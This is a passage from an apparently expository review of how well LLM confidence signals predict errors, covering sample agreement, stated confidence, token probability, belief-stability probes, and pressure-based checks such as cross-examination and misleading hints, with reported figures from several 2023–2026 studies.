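Even when a model answers a question the same way every time, questions about related facts may show how well it knows the subject. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. One asks who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). They then ask it again after a made-up discussion in which other AI agents all give the same wrong name, Jacob Palis. Across the 995 questions, this kind of pressure cut accuracy from 100% to 33.8%.

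This differs from pushback as defined here, because the model saw the wrong answers before giving any answer of its own. The fall in accuracy also depends heavily on the set-up. In a later test of the same model on a more carefully checked set of facts, accuracy was between 62% and 81% when its peers unanimously gave a wrong answer.

Xu and colleagues propose a score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, to predict which of these answers will survive. They write an average of about eight related questions for each fact, such as whether Viana is a mathematician, and sample the model ten times on each. The score is

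$$S_{NCB} = \hat{p}(a^* \mid q^*) \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}(a_i \mid q_i)^{1/m},$$

where $\hat{p}(a^* \mid q^*)$ is the share of samples that answer the original question correctly, $\hat{p}(a_i \mid q_i)$ is the same share for related question $i$, and $m$ is the number of related questions. The product is a geometric mean. Suppose the model always answers the original question correctly and gets three related questions right in 100%, 90% and 40% of samples. The score is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. If it never got the third question right, the score would be zero, however well it did on the others.

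Among answers with perfect or near-perfect agreement, those with higher scores held up better under pressure. Xu and colleagues compared the top 35% by score with the bottom 35% in four models. Under peer pressure, accuracy fell by 11% to 19% in the top groups and by 23% to 29% in the bottom groups. Agreement on the original question could not have separated these groups, because nearly all of the answers had the same agreement score. Asking the model to reconsider its reply also recovered many right answers, reducing the loss in Qwen3's bottom group from 28.8% to 16.0%.

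The score is a research measure. A system cannot compute it for a new question, because it counts correct answers and Xu and colleagues generate the related questions from the known right answer. A developer could instead generate them from the model's own answer and check whether the replies are consistent with each other. But a model with a coherent set of false beliefs might do well on this check, and Xu and colleagues do not test it.

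### Token probability before the challenge

Measuring agreement across samples takes many model calls. A confidence reading from the first answer would take fewer calls to predict whether the model will change its answer under pushback. However, this reading can come from token probabilities, stated confidence or a probe, and results for one can't be assumed to hold for the others.

Hu and Qu measured confidence by the probability of the option letter. This probability only weakly predicted which right answers the inserted lines would overturn, with a median AUROC of 0.62. Right answers with an initial probability above 0.99 still flipped between 52% and 70% of the time. After a flip, the new wrong answer had an average probability of 0.92, so judging by the final token probabilities alone, the answer would usually appear confident.

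Token probability also predicted resistance only weakly in reasoning models. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged nine of them, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, for eight rounds after each right answer. The challenges came in random order and ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that most people disagree. Low-confidence right answers flipped in 8.7% to 9.7% of cases and high-confidence ones in 3.8% to 5.2%. Low-confidence answers were therefore more likely to flip, but more than 90% of them still held. The same confidence scores had an AUROC of only 0.54 for predicting whether an answer was right.

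Li and colleagues conclude that long reasoning makes models overconfident, because the confidence scores averaged 96.1% and never fell below 78%. The scores are high partly because of the formula. Each score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of five tokens, four of which belong to the fixed phrase "The correct answer:". If those four are certain, an option letter with a probability of 0.5 gets a score of 87% (the fifth root of 0.5), and one with a probability of 0.8 gets 96%. This compression would not change the ranking of the answers, so it does not explain the low AUROC, but it does make the scores overstate the model's confidence in the letter. The breakdown by confidence also covers only 584 answers, about as many as one of the nine models got right, so the result may not apply to all nine.

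### Stated confidence before, during and after

Stated confidence is also a problem because models give so few different values. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) recorded it before several AI agents debated MMLU-Pro questions. Stated confidence averaged 97.4% for answers that stayed the same and 96.4% or 96.7% for those that later changed, depending on how the change came about. The standard deviation within each group was 5 to 9 points, so a gap of one point or less is almost useless for predicting whether a single answer will change.

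A drop in stated confidence during a conversation may be more informative than a single rating. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, had six models answer yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, then sent each up to four persuasive messages written by GPT-4o. After each message, they repeated the question in a side branch, separate from the main conversation, and treated whichever of "Yes" or "No" was more probable as the first token as the model's current belief. In one version, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

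When a model eventually gave in, its stated confidence started at an average of 4.2 and fell with each round until the answer changed, whereas confidence stayed high when the model held out. Models with lower initial confidence also tended to flip earlier. Stated confidence therefore gave some warning of a flip, although Huang and colleagues do not report how accurately it predicts flips for individual answers. The models they tested are also fairly old and mostly small, and only GPT-4o mini is closed.

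The result seems to conflict with *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of models that work with both images and text. In that study, mean stated confidence never changed by more than 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when repeated assertions had persuaded a model to give up a right answer. Both results may hold, because the experiments measure confidence at different points. The persuasion study tracks confidence in the original answer until the model gives it up, while *Geometric Parrots* compares confidence in the first answer with confidence in the second. A model could become less and less sure of 1494, switch to 1493, and then be as sure of 1493 as it had first been of 1494. A user who saw only the final answer and its confidence would not know that the model had changed its answer.

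### Asking for confidence can weaken resistance

Asking models for a confidence rating lowered their average resistance to persuasion in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Huang and colleagues had expected it to raise resistance, because people's attitudes tend to strengthen when they express them repeatedly. GPT-4o mini's resistance fell by 18.7 percentage points on average, and Qwen 2.5 72B became easier to persuade under every strategy on every dataset. The most extreme case was Qwen 2.5 7B on hate speech, where the share of answers that withstood the basic persuasive messages fell from 61.1% to 4.9%.

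Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B often scored higher on resistance when asked to rate their confidence. With the basic messages, Mistral's score on the medical questions rose by 23.4 points. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because the resistance score is 100% minus the share of all questions on which a right answer became wrong. A wrong first answer therefore counts as resistant, so if asking for a rating makes a model's first answers less accurate, its resistance appears to improve. Huang and colleagues also trained versions of the models to resist persuasion, and five of the six gave less accurate first answers when they also had to state their confidence. The trained Mistral's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.1%.

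The researchers suggest that giving a rating may reveal doubts the model would otherwise leave unstated, that the rating may be only loosely related to what the model represents internally, or that producing it may interfere with the main task. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Whatever the cause, a developer who collects both signals in one conversation may change one by measuring the other. Saadat and Nemzer avoided this by using separate copies of the conversation to ask for confidence and to send each challenge.

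Giving a model its own confidence score also did not help it resist pushback. Li and colleagues added scores calculated from token probabilities to the conversation, a method that had made earlier models more consistent. Average accuracy under challenge was 98.3% with these scores, 98.5% without them and 98.9% with random numbers between 50% and 100%. The differences are tiny and give no reason to think the real scores helped.

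### Graded belief stability

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* suggests that two beliefs that look equally strong when examined separately may differ in stability because of the model's other beliefs. For example, a model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo may then be easier to dislodge.

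The paper defines the graded stability of a believed statement $P$ as

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{total number of statements } x},$$

where $x$ ranges over all the other statements in the test set that the model does not disbelieve. The probabilities are probe readings. A probe classifies each statement as true, false or neither from the model's activations, and $t$ is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements it classifies as believed. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, the researchers feed the model a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and apply another probe. If there are 1,000 other statements and the belief about Oslo stays above $t$ for 880 of them, its stability is 0.88.

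In twelve open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for word definitions. The absolute values mean little, because another way of estimating the conditional probabilities gave scores closer to 1, though it ranked the beliefs in a broadly similar order.

How strongly a model believes a statement only partly predicts how stable that belief is. On beliefs held out from the fitting, the probability the probe assigned to a statement explained, by itself, a median of 46% of the variation in stability for cities, 39% for medicines and 47% for definitions. Some of the remaining variation could have been noise, but different models tended to have the same unusually stable or fragile beliefs. The correlations between models were modest, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31, and may partly reflect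 the shared statements and probing method.

To test whether stability matters under pushback, the researchers paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. Each model judged a statement true or false and then faced three challenges from a disagreeing user. After each challenge, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to its first judgment. On average, this probability moved more for the less stable belief of each pair in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36, and entirely below zero in one. The typical difference was small, at 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for definitions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

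The measure of movement averages the absolute changes in probability, so a belief that grew stronger after a challenge counts the same as one that weakened by the same amount. A model could also move a long way without changing its answer, or change its answer after a small move if it started close to the boundary between answers. The test supports the idea that resistance depends on more than the strength of a single belief, but it does not show which answers a user could overturn.

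## Does stated confidence or sampling predict error better?

In reasoning models, stated confidence is usually slightly better than agreement among a handful of samples at ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct. In several other models, agreement is better. Averaging the two usually works better than using either alone, and both can come from the same calls, whereas measuring resistance to pushback requires a separate conversation with the model.

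### Seventeen tasks, up to eight samples

Del and colleagues tested three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks. Three tasks are in mathematics, eight in other technical subjects, and six in what they call humanities, which includes law, business and psychology. Most of the questions come from MMLU-Pro. They drew ten replies per question, each with its own reasoning, answer and confidence percentage. They then repeatedly picked $K$ of the ten at random to estimate how well each signal would predict error with $K$ samples.

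Agreement, $A$, is again the majority answer's share of the vote. Stated confidence, $V$, is the average percentage given with that answer, and the combined score is a weighted average of the two:

$$V = \frac{\sum_i m_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i}, \qquad \text{combined} = \lambda A + (1-\lambda)V.$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence stated in sample $i$, $m_i$ is 1 if that sample gives the majority answer and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 unless noted. If two replies give 1494 with 90% and 80% confidence, agreement is 1, stated confidence is 0.85 and the combined score is 0.925. If the second reply gives 1493 instead, a coin toss decides which answer counts as the majority. If 1494 wins, agreement is 0.5, stated confidence is 0.9 and the combined score is 0.7.

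The table gives the AUROC for each group of tasks, averaged over the models.

| Tasks | Signal | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Other technical | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
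| | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

Outside mathematics, a single stated confidence percentage predicts error about as well as agreement among five samples. In all three groups, a score combining both signals from two samples predicts error better than either signal alone from eight samples. Using six more samples for the combined score adds only 2 to 4 percentage points.

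### Where agreement wins

Del and colleagues write that agreement does not overtake stated confidence within eight samples. This is true of the averages above, but not of four of the 17 tasks. These are the AUROCs for those four tasks and, for comparison, four others.

| Task | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.574 | 0.594 | 0.668 | 0.654 |
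| AIME | 0.664 | 0.817 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| Physics | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.823 |
| Engineering | 0.792 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.865 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 0.787 | 0.849 | 0.776 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 0.687 | 0.775 | 0.707 | 0.777 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.746 | 0.808 | 0.754 | 0.803 |
| Business | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.763 | 0.843 |

The difference is tiny in physics and engineering but larger in law. On law questions, all three models' stated confidence predicted errors only slightly better than chance, and averaging eight percentages barely helped. Law, AIME and GPQA Diamond are the three tasks where two samples combining both signals do worse than eight samples of the better signal alone.

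Results on AIME, a set of 60 competition problems, are very uncertain. gpt-oss-20b gets about 96% of them right in a single attempt, so its AUROC depends on how the signal ranks two or three wrong answers. The standard deviation of its AUROC for one stated percentage is 21 percentage points.

AIME also makes up a third of the mathematics average. Without it, agreement among eight samples drops from 0.794 to 0.742, well below stated confidence at 0.812. The gain from one stated percentage to two combined samples shrinks from 12.9 points to 7.9, not far above the 6.4 points in each of the other groups. Del and colleagues suggest that the signals complement each other best in mathematics because developers train reasoning models heavily on it, but much of that advantage may come from AIME's 60 problems.

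The wording of the request also affects how well stated confidence predicts error. In the main experiment, the prompt encouraged models to reflect on how certain they were. In a separate comparison, a plain request for a percentage raised the AUROC in mathematics from 0.694 to 0.732, with most of the gain on AIME, but lowered it in the humanities from 0.714 to 0.700. When the model was told to reread its reasoning and check the steps before giving a percentage, the mathematics AUROC was 0.738, a much smaller improvement than a second sample gave.

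### Why a second sample helps so much

Del and colleagues measured how similarly the two signals rank answers with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of answer pairs that the signals put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. The correlation was lowest with two samples and rose as they added more, and it was lower in mathematics than elsewhere. The combined score improved most where the correlation was lowest.

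Averaging stated confidence with agreement across samples can cancel errors that the two signals do not share. If a model states 95% for a wrong answer and 90% for a right one, but its samples agree only on the right one, the average ranks the right answer higher. If both signals ranked answers identically, they would misrank the same answers, and averaging would correct nothing. Low correlation is not enough, though, because a random number is uncorrelated with both signals and adding it to the average would make the ranking worse.

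Ties probably explain much of the gain at two samples. Two answers can only match or differ, so many questions get the same agreement score. Suppose the samples match on 95% of the questions where the scored answer is right and on 60% of those where it is wrong. Agreement then ranks 38% of right–wrong pairs correctly and 3% incorrectly, and leaves 59% tied, for an AUROC of 0.675. If stated confidence orders 70% of the tied pairs correctly, using it to break ties raises the AUROC to 0.793.

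The combined score ranks nearly all the answers with matching samples above the rest, and uses stated confidence to order the answers within each group. With equal weights, a disagreement between two samples lowers an answer's score by 0.25. An answer whose samples disagree can therefore outrank one whose samples match only if its stated confidence is more than 50 percentage points higher. This requires the answer with matching samples to have a stated confidence below 50%, and models rarely state such low values.

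This may also be why the exact weights hardly matter. Del and colleagues found nearly the same AUROC across a wide range of $\lambda$, with a clear drop only when they left out one signal. With eight samples, agreement can take more values, so there are fewer ties for stated confidence to break.

### Twenty-four methods on four models

Wang and Zhang compared a much wider range of methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They used four datasets. Three have open-ended questions: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and CoQA (questions in a conversation about a passage). The fourth is TruthfulQA, which they used in multiple-choice form. The table gives averages over the models for some of the methods. A dash means they did not test the method in that format.

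| Family | Method | Open: AUROC | Open: ECE | Choice: AUROC | Choice: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, one reply | Hedging phrase | 0.698 | 0.254 | 0.746 | 0.199 |
| | Single number | 0.722 | 0.235 | 0.758 | 0.173 |
| | Two guesses with probabilities | 0.746 | 0.210 | 0.800 | 0.156 |
| | Full distribution | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.795 | 0.089 |
| Stated, five replies | Single number | 0.808 | 0.121 | 0.809 | 0.110 |
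| | Full distribution | 0.825 | 0.086 | 0.844 | 0.060 |
| Agreement, five replies | Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 | 0.692 | 0.166 |
| | SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.151 | – | – |
| Hybrid | BSDetector | 0.776 | 0.173 | – | – |
| | DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 | – | – |
| | SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 | 0.765 | 0.099 |

The agreement methods do not produce probabilities, so Wang and Zhang had to map the methods' scores to confidences. This makes the methods' ECE less comparable than their AUROC.

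BSDetector, a hybrid, gives 70% of the weight to agreement and 30% to the model's verdict on its own answer ("correct", "incorrect" or "not sure"). It did no better than SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether other samples contradict the answer. DiNCo, another hybrid, adds up the model's stated confidence in an answer and in its rivals. If the total exceeds 100%, DiNCo divides the confidence in the answer by that total. For example, if a model gives 90% to 1494 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1493, the total is 150%, so the confidence in 1494 becomes 90/150, or 60%. DiNCo then averages this confidence with agreement.

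SteerConf asks the question under prompts that urge anything from great caution to great confidence. With mean confidence $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and majority share $\kappa$, its score is

$$C = \mu \cdot \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu} \cdot \kappa.$$

Suppose five prompts produce confidences of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, and four of the answers match. The score is 0.7 × 0.83 × 0.8, or about 0.47. The 0.7 is the mean confidence, the 0.8 is the share of answers that match, and the 0.83 lowers the score because the confidence varies with the tone of the prompt.

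Averaging stated confidence over five replies worked nearly as well as the best hybrid, and it may itself be a hybrid. Wang and Zhang attribute one of its failures to a few inconsistent replies lowering the aggregated confidence. Those replies could not lower an average taken only over replies that gave the chosen answer, so the score seems to include some agreement between replies. If so, the increase from 0.722 to 0.808 for a single number is another example of the gain that Del and colleagues found.

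Using five replies instead of one worsened GPT-5-mini's calibration on CoQA. The model answered about 95% of the questions correctly, and its single stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.010. With five replies, the ECE rose to 0.108, because occasional disagreement among them lowered a confidence that was already about right.

The ranking of methods changed with the question format. On open-ended questions, semantic entropy beat a single stated number, but in the multiple-choice test all four ways of stating confidence in one reply beat semantic entropy. SteerConf fell from first place to tenth of the 16 methods in that test. The top two methods there, T3 (0.858) and UF Calibration (0.856), were built for multiple choice. T3 has the model argue for every option before it assigns probabilities, and UF Calibration combines agreement with a test of how firmly the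 model sticks to an option.

The order also depends on the model. This table averages the AUROC over the three open-ended datasets.

| Model | Single number, one reply | Semantic entropy, five replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.728 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.665 | 0.779 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.726 | 0.779 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.766 | 0.717 |

A developer who had tested only Qwen3-30B would choose sampling, while one who had tested only GPT-5-mini would ask the model for its confidence, which takes one call instead of five.

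### Why studies disagree

Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions can easily coincide because there are few options. TruthfulQA also tests common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat consistently. Because the benchmark changes both the format and the subject, it cannot show how much of semantic entropy's decline comes from the format. Agreement can also predict errors poorly when the format is open. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers, agreement among eight samples from Qwen3-30B-A3B had an AUROC of only 0.597, which suggests that the model usually repeated its few mistakes.

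**Reasoning length.** Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort and compared the results at equal token budgets. With long reasoning, agreement predicted error much less well, while stated confidence remained a strong predictor. Althoubi similarly found that agreement predicted error slightly less well in two Qwen3 models when reasoning was turned on. This effect could also help explain why GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, is the exception in the table above. Another possible explanation, from Wang and Zhang, is that GPT-5-mini words the same answer in more varied ways and so appears less consistent than it is.

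A method can earn a higher AUROC if its wrong answers are easier to detect, so it matters which answer each method scores. Del and colleagues score the same majority answer with every signal, so their comparisons at a given number of samples are fair. However, the majority answer can change as samples are added. On AIME, accuracy rose from 81% with one sample to 87% with eight, so the AUROCs in a row of the first table describe slightly different sets of right and wrong answers. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, semantic entropy scores a separate low-temperature reply, while the aggregated stated-confidence methods choose their own answer from the samples. The average difference in accuracy is under one percentage point, but on TruthfulQA with DeepSeek-V3.2, only 66% of the answers T3 chose were right, compared with 78% of the low-temperature replies.

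Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how much small choices in the measurement protocol can affect a comparison. They compared stated confidence with token probability, not sampling, using five open models on four datasets. They held the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when measuring its token probability.

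Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 when measured after the bare question, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. It had an AUROC of 0.757 when measured after the prompt that originally produced the answer, and predicted error better than stated confidence did. The better signal changed in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, although in five of those the difference between the signals was too uncertain to confirm the change. Most of the shift came from the instructions in the prompt. Even between two prompts that didn't ask for confidence, the better signal could differ.

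The rule for marking answers affected calibration much more than ranking. With token probability read after the bare question, requiring an exact match with the reference answer changed the difference in ECE by 0.181 and the difference in AUROC by 0.033. Stricter marking lowers accuracy, which widens the gap between score and accuracy for overconfident scores and narrows it for underconfident ones.

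Comparisons with sampling involve similar choices. Wang and Zhang leave the request for confidence out of the prompt when they measure agreement, whereas Del and colleagues take both signals from the same replies. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure agreement under different instructions. Kim and Kang recommend reporting the full prompts, which answer was scored and the marking rule, giving a ranking measure alongside ECE, and calling one method better only when the confidence intervals support it.

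### Seven languages

All the comparisons so far used English questions. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. The models answered 1,000 four-option questions in each language. To measure agreement, the researchers drew ten samples. To put numbers on hedging phrases, they asked native speakers for the lowest and highest probability each phrase suggested, then fitted a probability distribution to the replies.

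Terranova and colleagues found that the probability of the option letter was the best calibrated signal overall, followed by sample agreement, hedging phrases and, last, stated percentages. This order seems to contradict Del and colleagues' results, but those concern only AUROC, not calibration. Terranova and colleagues' multilingual prompts also told the models to reply with just a letter, or a letter and a confidence, so there was no long reasoning to make the samples converge or to inform the stated number.

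Token probabilities lost their advantage on open-ended questions. In a smaller test of five models, average token probability had an ECE of 0.537 and hedging phrases had an ECE of 0.490, and neither had an AUROC above 0.57. Even in multiple choice, the ECE of the letter probabilities rose from 0.11 with a plain prompt to 0.28 when the prompt also asked for a hedging phrase and gave examples, which fits what Kim and Kang found.

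Averaged over models and methods, English had the best calibration and the best AUROC. Its calibration was statistically significantly better than that of every other language except French. Models also answered more questions correctly in English, but Terranova and colleagues still found a link between language and calibration after adjusting for accuracy. The differences between languages were smaller and more consistent for token probabilities and agreement across samples than for hedging phrases and percentages, so a stated-confidence threshold that works in English needs to be checked separately in Japanese or Hindi.

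Hedges are difficult to interpret partly because people read them differently across languages. Italian and Hindi speakers read low-certainty phrases in their languages as more confident than speakers of most other languages did, and Japanese speakers read high-certainty phrases as less confident. Converting words such as "probably" to the same number in every language would therefore misstate the model's confidence in some of them.

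Training models to follow instructions generally improved the AUROC of token probabilities and agreement across samples but made their calibration worse, while it improved the calibration of hedges and percentages. Studies of base models and chat models could therefore reach different conclusions about which signal is better.

### What one signal adds to another

A signal's AUROC does not show how much it would improve a system that already uses another signal. In history, agreement and stated confidence from eight samples have almost the same AUROC (0.666 and 0.675), and combining them raises it to 0.716. On GSM8K, Qwen3-30B-A3B's stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.777 alone and 0.780 with agreement added. In law, stated confidence is weak by itself, and adding it to agreement raises the AUROC only from 0.668 to 0.681. On average within each group of tasks, adding stated confidence to agreement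 among eight samples raises the AUROC by between 6 and 9 percentage points.

Stated confidence can add much less once a system has other information. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) combined it with two scores from models' written reasoning. The coverage score uses a second model to estimate whether the right answer is among the candidates that a model has proposed. The geometry score uses embeddings to measure how close the reasoning is to a candidate answer near the end of the text. They calculate this score from the second-to-last stretch of text because the last one often just restates the model's chosen answer, whether or not it is correct.

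Coverage contributed independent information in all 18 combinations of benchmark, reasoning model and source of candidates, geometry in 16, and stated confidence in only six. This is compatible with the large gains Del and colleagues found, because they added stated confidence to a vote count, which contains no information about the reasoning behind each answer. A score based on the reasoning may already contain much of what the model would report as its confidence.

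Combining all three scores from four samples beat agreement among eight samples in all six tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using similar total compute. The median AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.71 for agreement. Because the combined method can also choose a different answer from the vote, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues ran a control on the 18 combinations, making it score the vote's answer instead. It still had a median advantage of 0.060, so most of the improvement came from better scores rather than better answers.

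## Do scores built on pressure catch errors that the other signals miss?

Agreement and stated confidence both fail on a wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample and states with high confidence. Several methods put an answer under pressure and score the result, which might catch such errors. Some of these scores rank answers well, but the published comparisons pool these errors with ones that are easier to detect, so they don't show whether pressure catches errors that the other signals miss.

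### Errors that barely show in the samples

Questions that invite common misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA, are a good place to look for these errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on this benchmark using five replies per question. It averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but varied so much within each group that the AUROC was only 0.58. Probes fitted to the models' activations reached 0.77 to 0.92. The activations therefore seem to contain information about these errors that is barely detectable in the samples, although a probe trained on answers labelled right or wrong may also learn quirks of the benchmark.

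Pressure that changes only weakly held answers would add little, because repeated sampling often exposes those answers too. To expose an error that the model makes every time, pressure would probably have to make the model use knowledge or do work that the original question did not call for.

### Cross-examination by a second model

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) uses a form of courtroom cross-examination to check a model's claims. One model, the examiner, writes questions about a claim made by another, the examinee. The examinee answers, the examiner may ask follow-up questions for up to five turns, and the examiner then rules the claim correct or incorrect. An unclear verdict counts as a rejection. The same model can play both roles under different prompts.

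The examiner never tells the examinee that it is wrong, so the only pressure is to give consistent answers. In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage is, the examinee answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

The tests used 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo in both roles, with a majority verdict over three examinations, and compares them with asking the model, yes or no, whether it is sure of its claim, which is a crude form of stated confidence. The AUROCs are calculated from the published detection rates and accuracies.

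| Dataset | Errors caught: "sure?" | Errors caught: examination | AUROC: "sure?" | AUROC: examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 25% | 76% | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 18% | 81% | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Natural Questions | 29% | 76% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| PopQA | 36% | 84% | 0.62 | 0.85 |

On PopQA, where 54% of the claims were wrong, the examiner would accept about 47% of all claims, and about 18% of those would be wrong.

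For GPT-3, Cohen and colleagues also compared cross-examination with a threshold on token probability. On TriviaQA, the threshold caught 84% of the errors, but only 40% of the claims it rejected were wrong. Cross-examination caught 72% of the errors, and 83% of the claims it rejected were wrong.

The study did not compare its method with agreement across samples, and the two probably overlap a good deal. In a manual check of 96 examinations, about 60% included a rewording of the original question. A rewording exposed the Hera error, and a few extra samples might have exposed it too. But in most of the successful detections (70% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo), the examiner also asked about something that would have to be true if the claim were true, which resampling the original question does not do.

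Some of the gain also seems to come from repetition. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 had an F1 score of 0.685 with one full examination, 0.683 without follow-up questions, and 0.780 with a vote over three full examinations. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of errors caught and the share of rejections that are justified. The paper attributes the gap between 0.683 and 0.780 to the follow-up questions. But if the version without them was a single run, as the figures suggest, the vote accounts for nearly all of the gap.

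Cross-examination is weakest at catching errors that are consistent with the model's other answers. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one wrong answer during questioning. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six, and eight faces), and when the examiner asked how many vertices an octahedron has, it again answered eight. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model may hold a consistent set of false beliefs.

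GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected 87% to 99% of the false claims that a model had made up on request, compared with 76% to 84% of its genuine errors. These models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but a test that uses made-up claims would probably still overstate how many real errors a method can catch.

### Wrong answers planted in the prompt

A more direct form of pressure is to suggest a wrong answer. In the 2024 paper *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong and colleagues asked a question several times and added misleading hints, such as a remark that the answer might be 1493. Agreement among the replies depends both on how easily the hints change the model's answer and on random variation. Xiong and colleagues compared this method with plain resampling and rewording, and found that no technique they tested was consistently the best.

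Dang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, applied the idea to models that take both images and text, adding the hint "The true answer is" followed by a wrong option. Across nine datasets, a single hint led twelve open models to change 65% of their right answers. The paper proposes the flip rate as a replacement for repeated sampling that takes less computation, since it says sampling needs 5 to 15 replies per question. It also reports that higher flip rates go with lower consistency and accuracy.

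That correlation supports using a hint in place of sampling, but not alongside it, because similar signals miss the same errors. The high flip rate also limits the signal. If 65% of right answers flip, the AUROC can't exceed 0.675, even if every wrong answer flips too. The measure also needs an answer key, because it starts from right answers and the hint must name a wrong option. Without one, a deployed system could only suggest an option that differs from the model's answer, and that option would sometimes be right.

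Training can also change what a flip means. After Dang and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 examples with misleading hints, the flip rate fell to 7% for direct hints and 33% for indirect ones, such as a note that blue buses are rare in cities. A threshold set before such training would no longer work afterwards.

Another 2024 paper, *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* by Feng and colleagues, challenges the model with conflicting passages instead of a bare hint. Other models write passages supporting alternative answers, and the system withholds the original answer if these passages sway the model. The paper also tests a cooperative method, in which other models give feedback on the answer. In tests with three models on four question-answering tasks, the two methods improved the accuracy of the decision to answer or abstain by up to 19.3% over the strongest baseline. That figure is the maximum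 across both methods, so it does not isolate the effect of the conflicting passages.

*Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) also uses misleading prompts, in a tool that detects malicious programs on blockchains. The tool asks a model to assign probabilities to four levels ranging from benign to malicious, under both normal and misleading prompts, and combines the replies according to their entropy. It found 92% of the malicious programs, but the model also works from a plain-language description of the code and several other analyses, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the misleading prompts.

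### Repeating a candidate answer

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, a 2024 paper by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, puts one of the model's own answers into the prompt, sometimes many times, and asks the question again. If a question has several right answers, a model that knows them should not be swayed by seeing one of them. If the model is guessing, the displayed answer may pull it along. The score measures this pull as mutual information,

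$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $a$ is the displayed answer and $b$ the next one.

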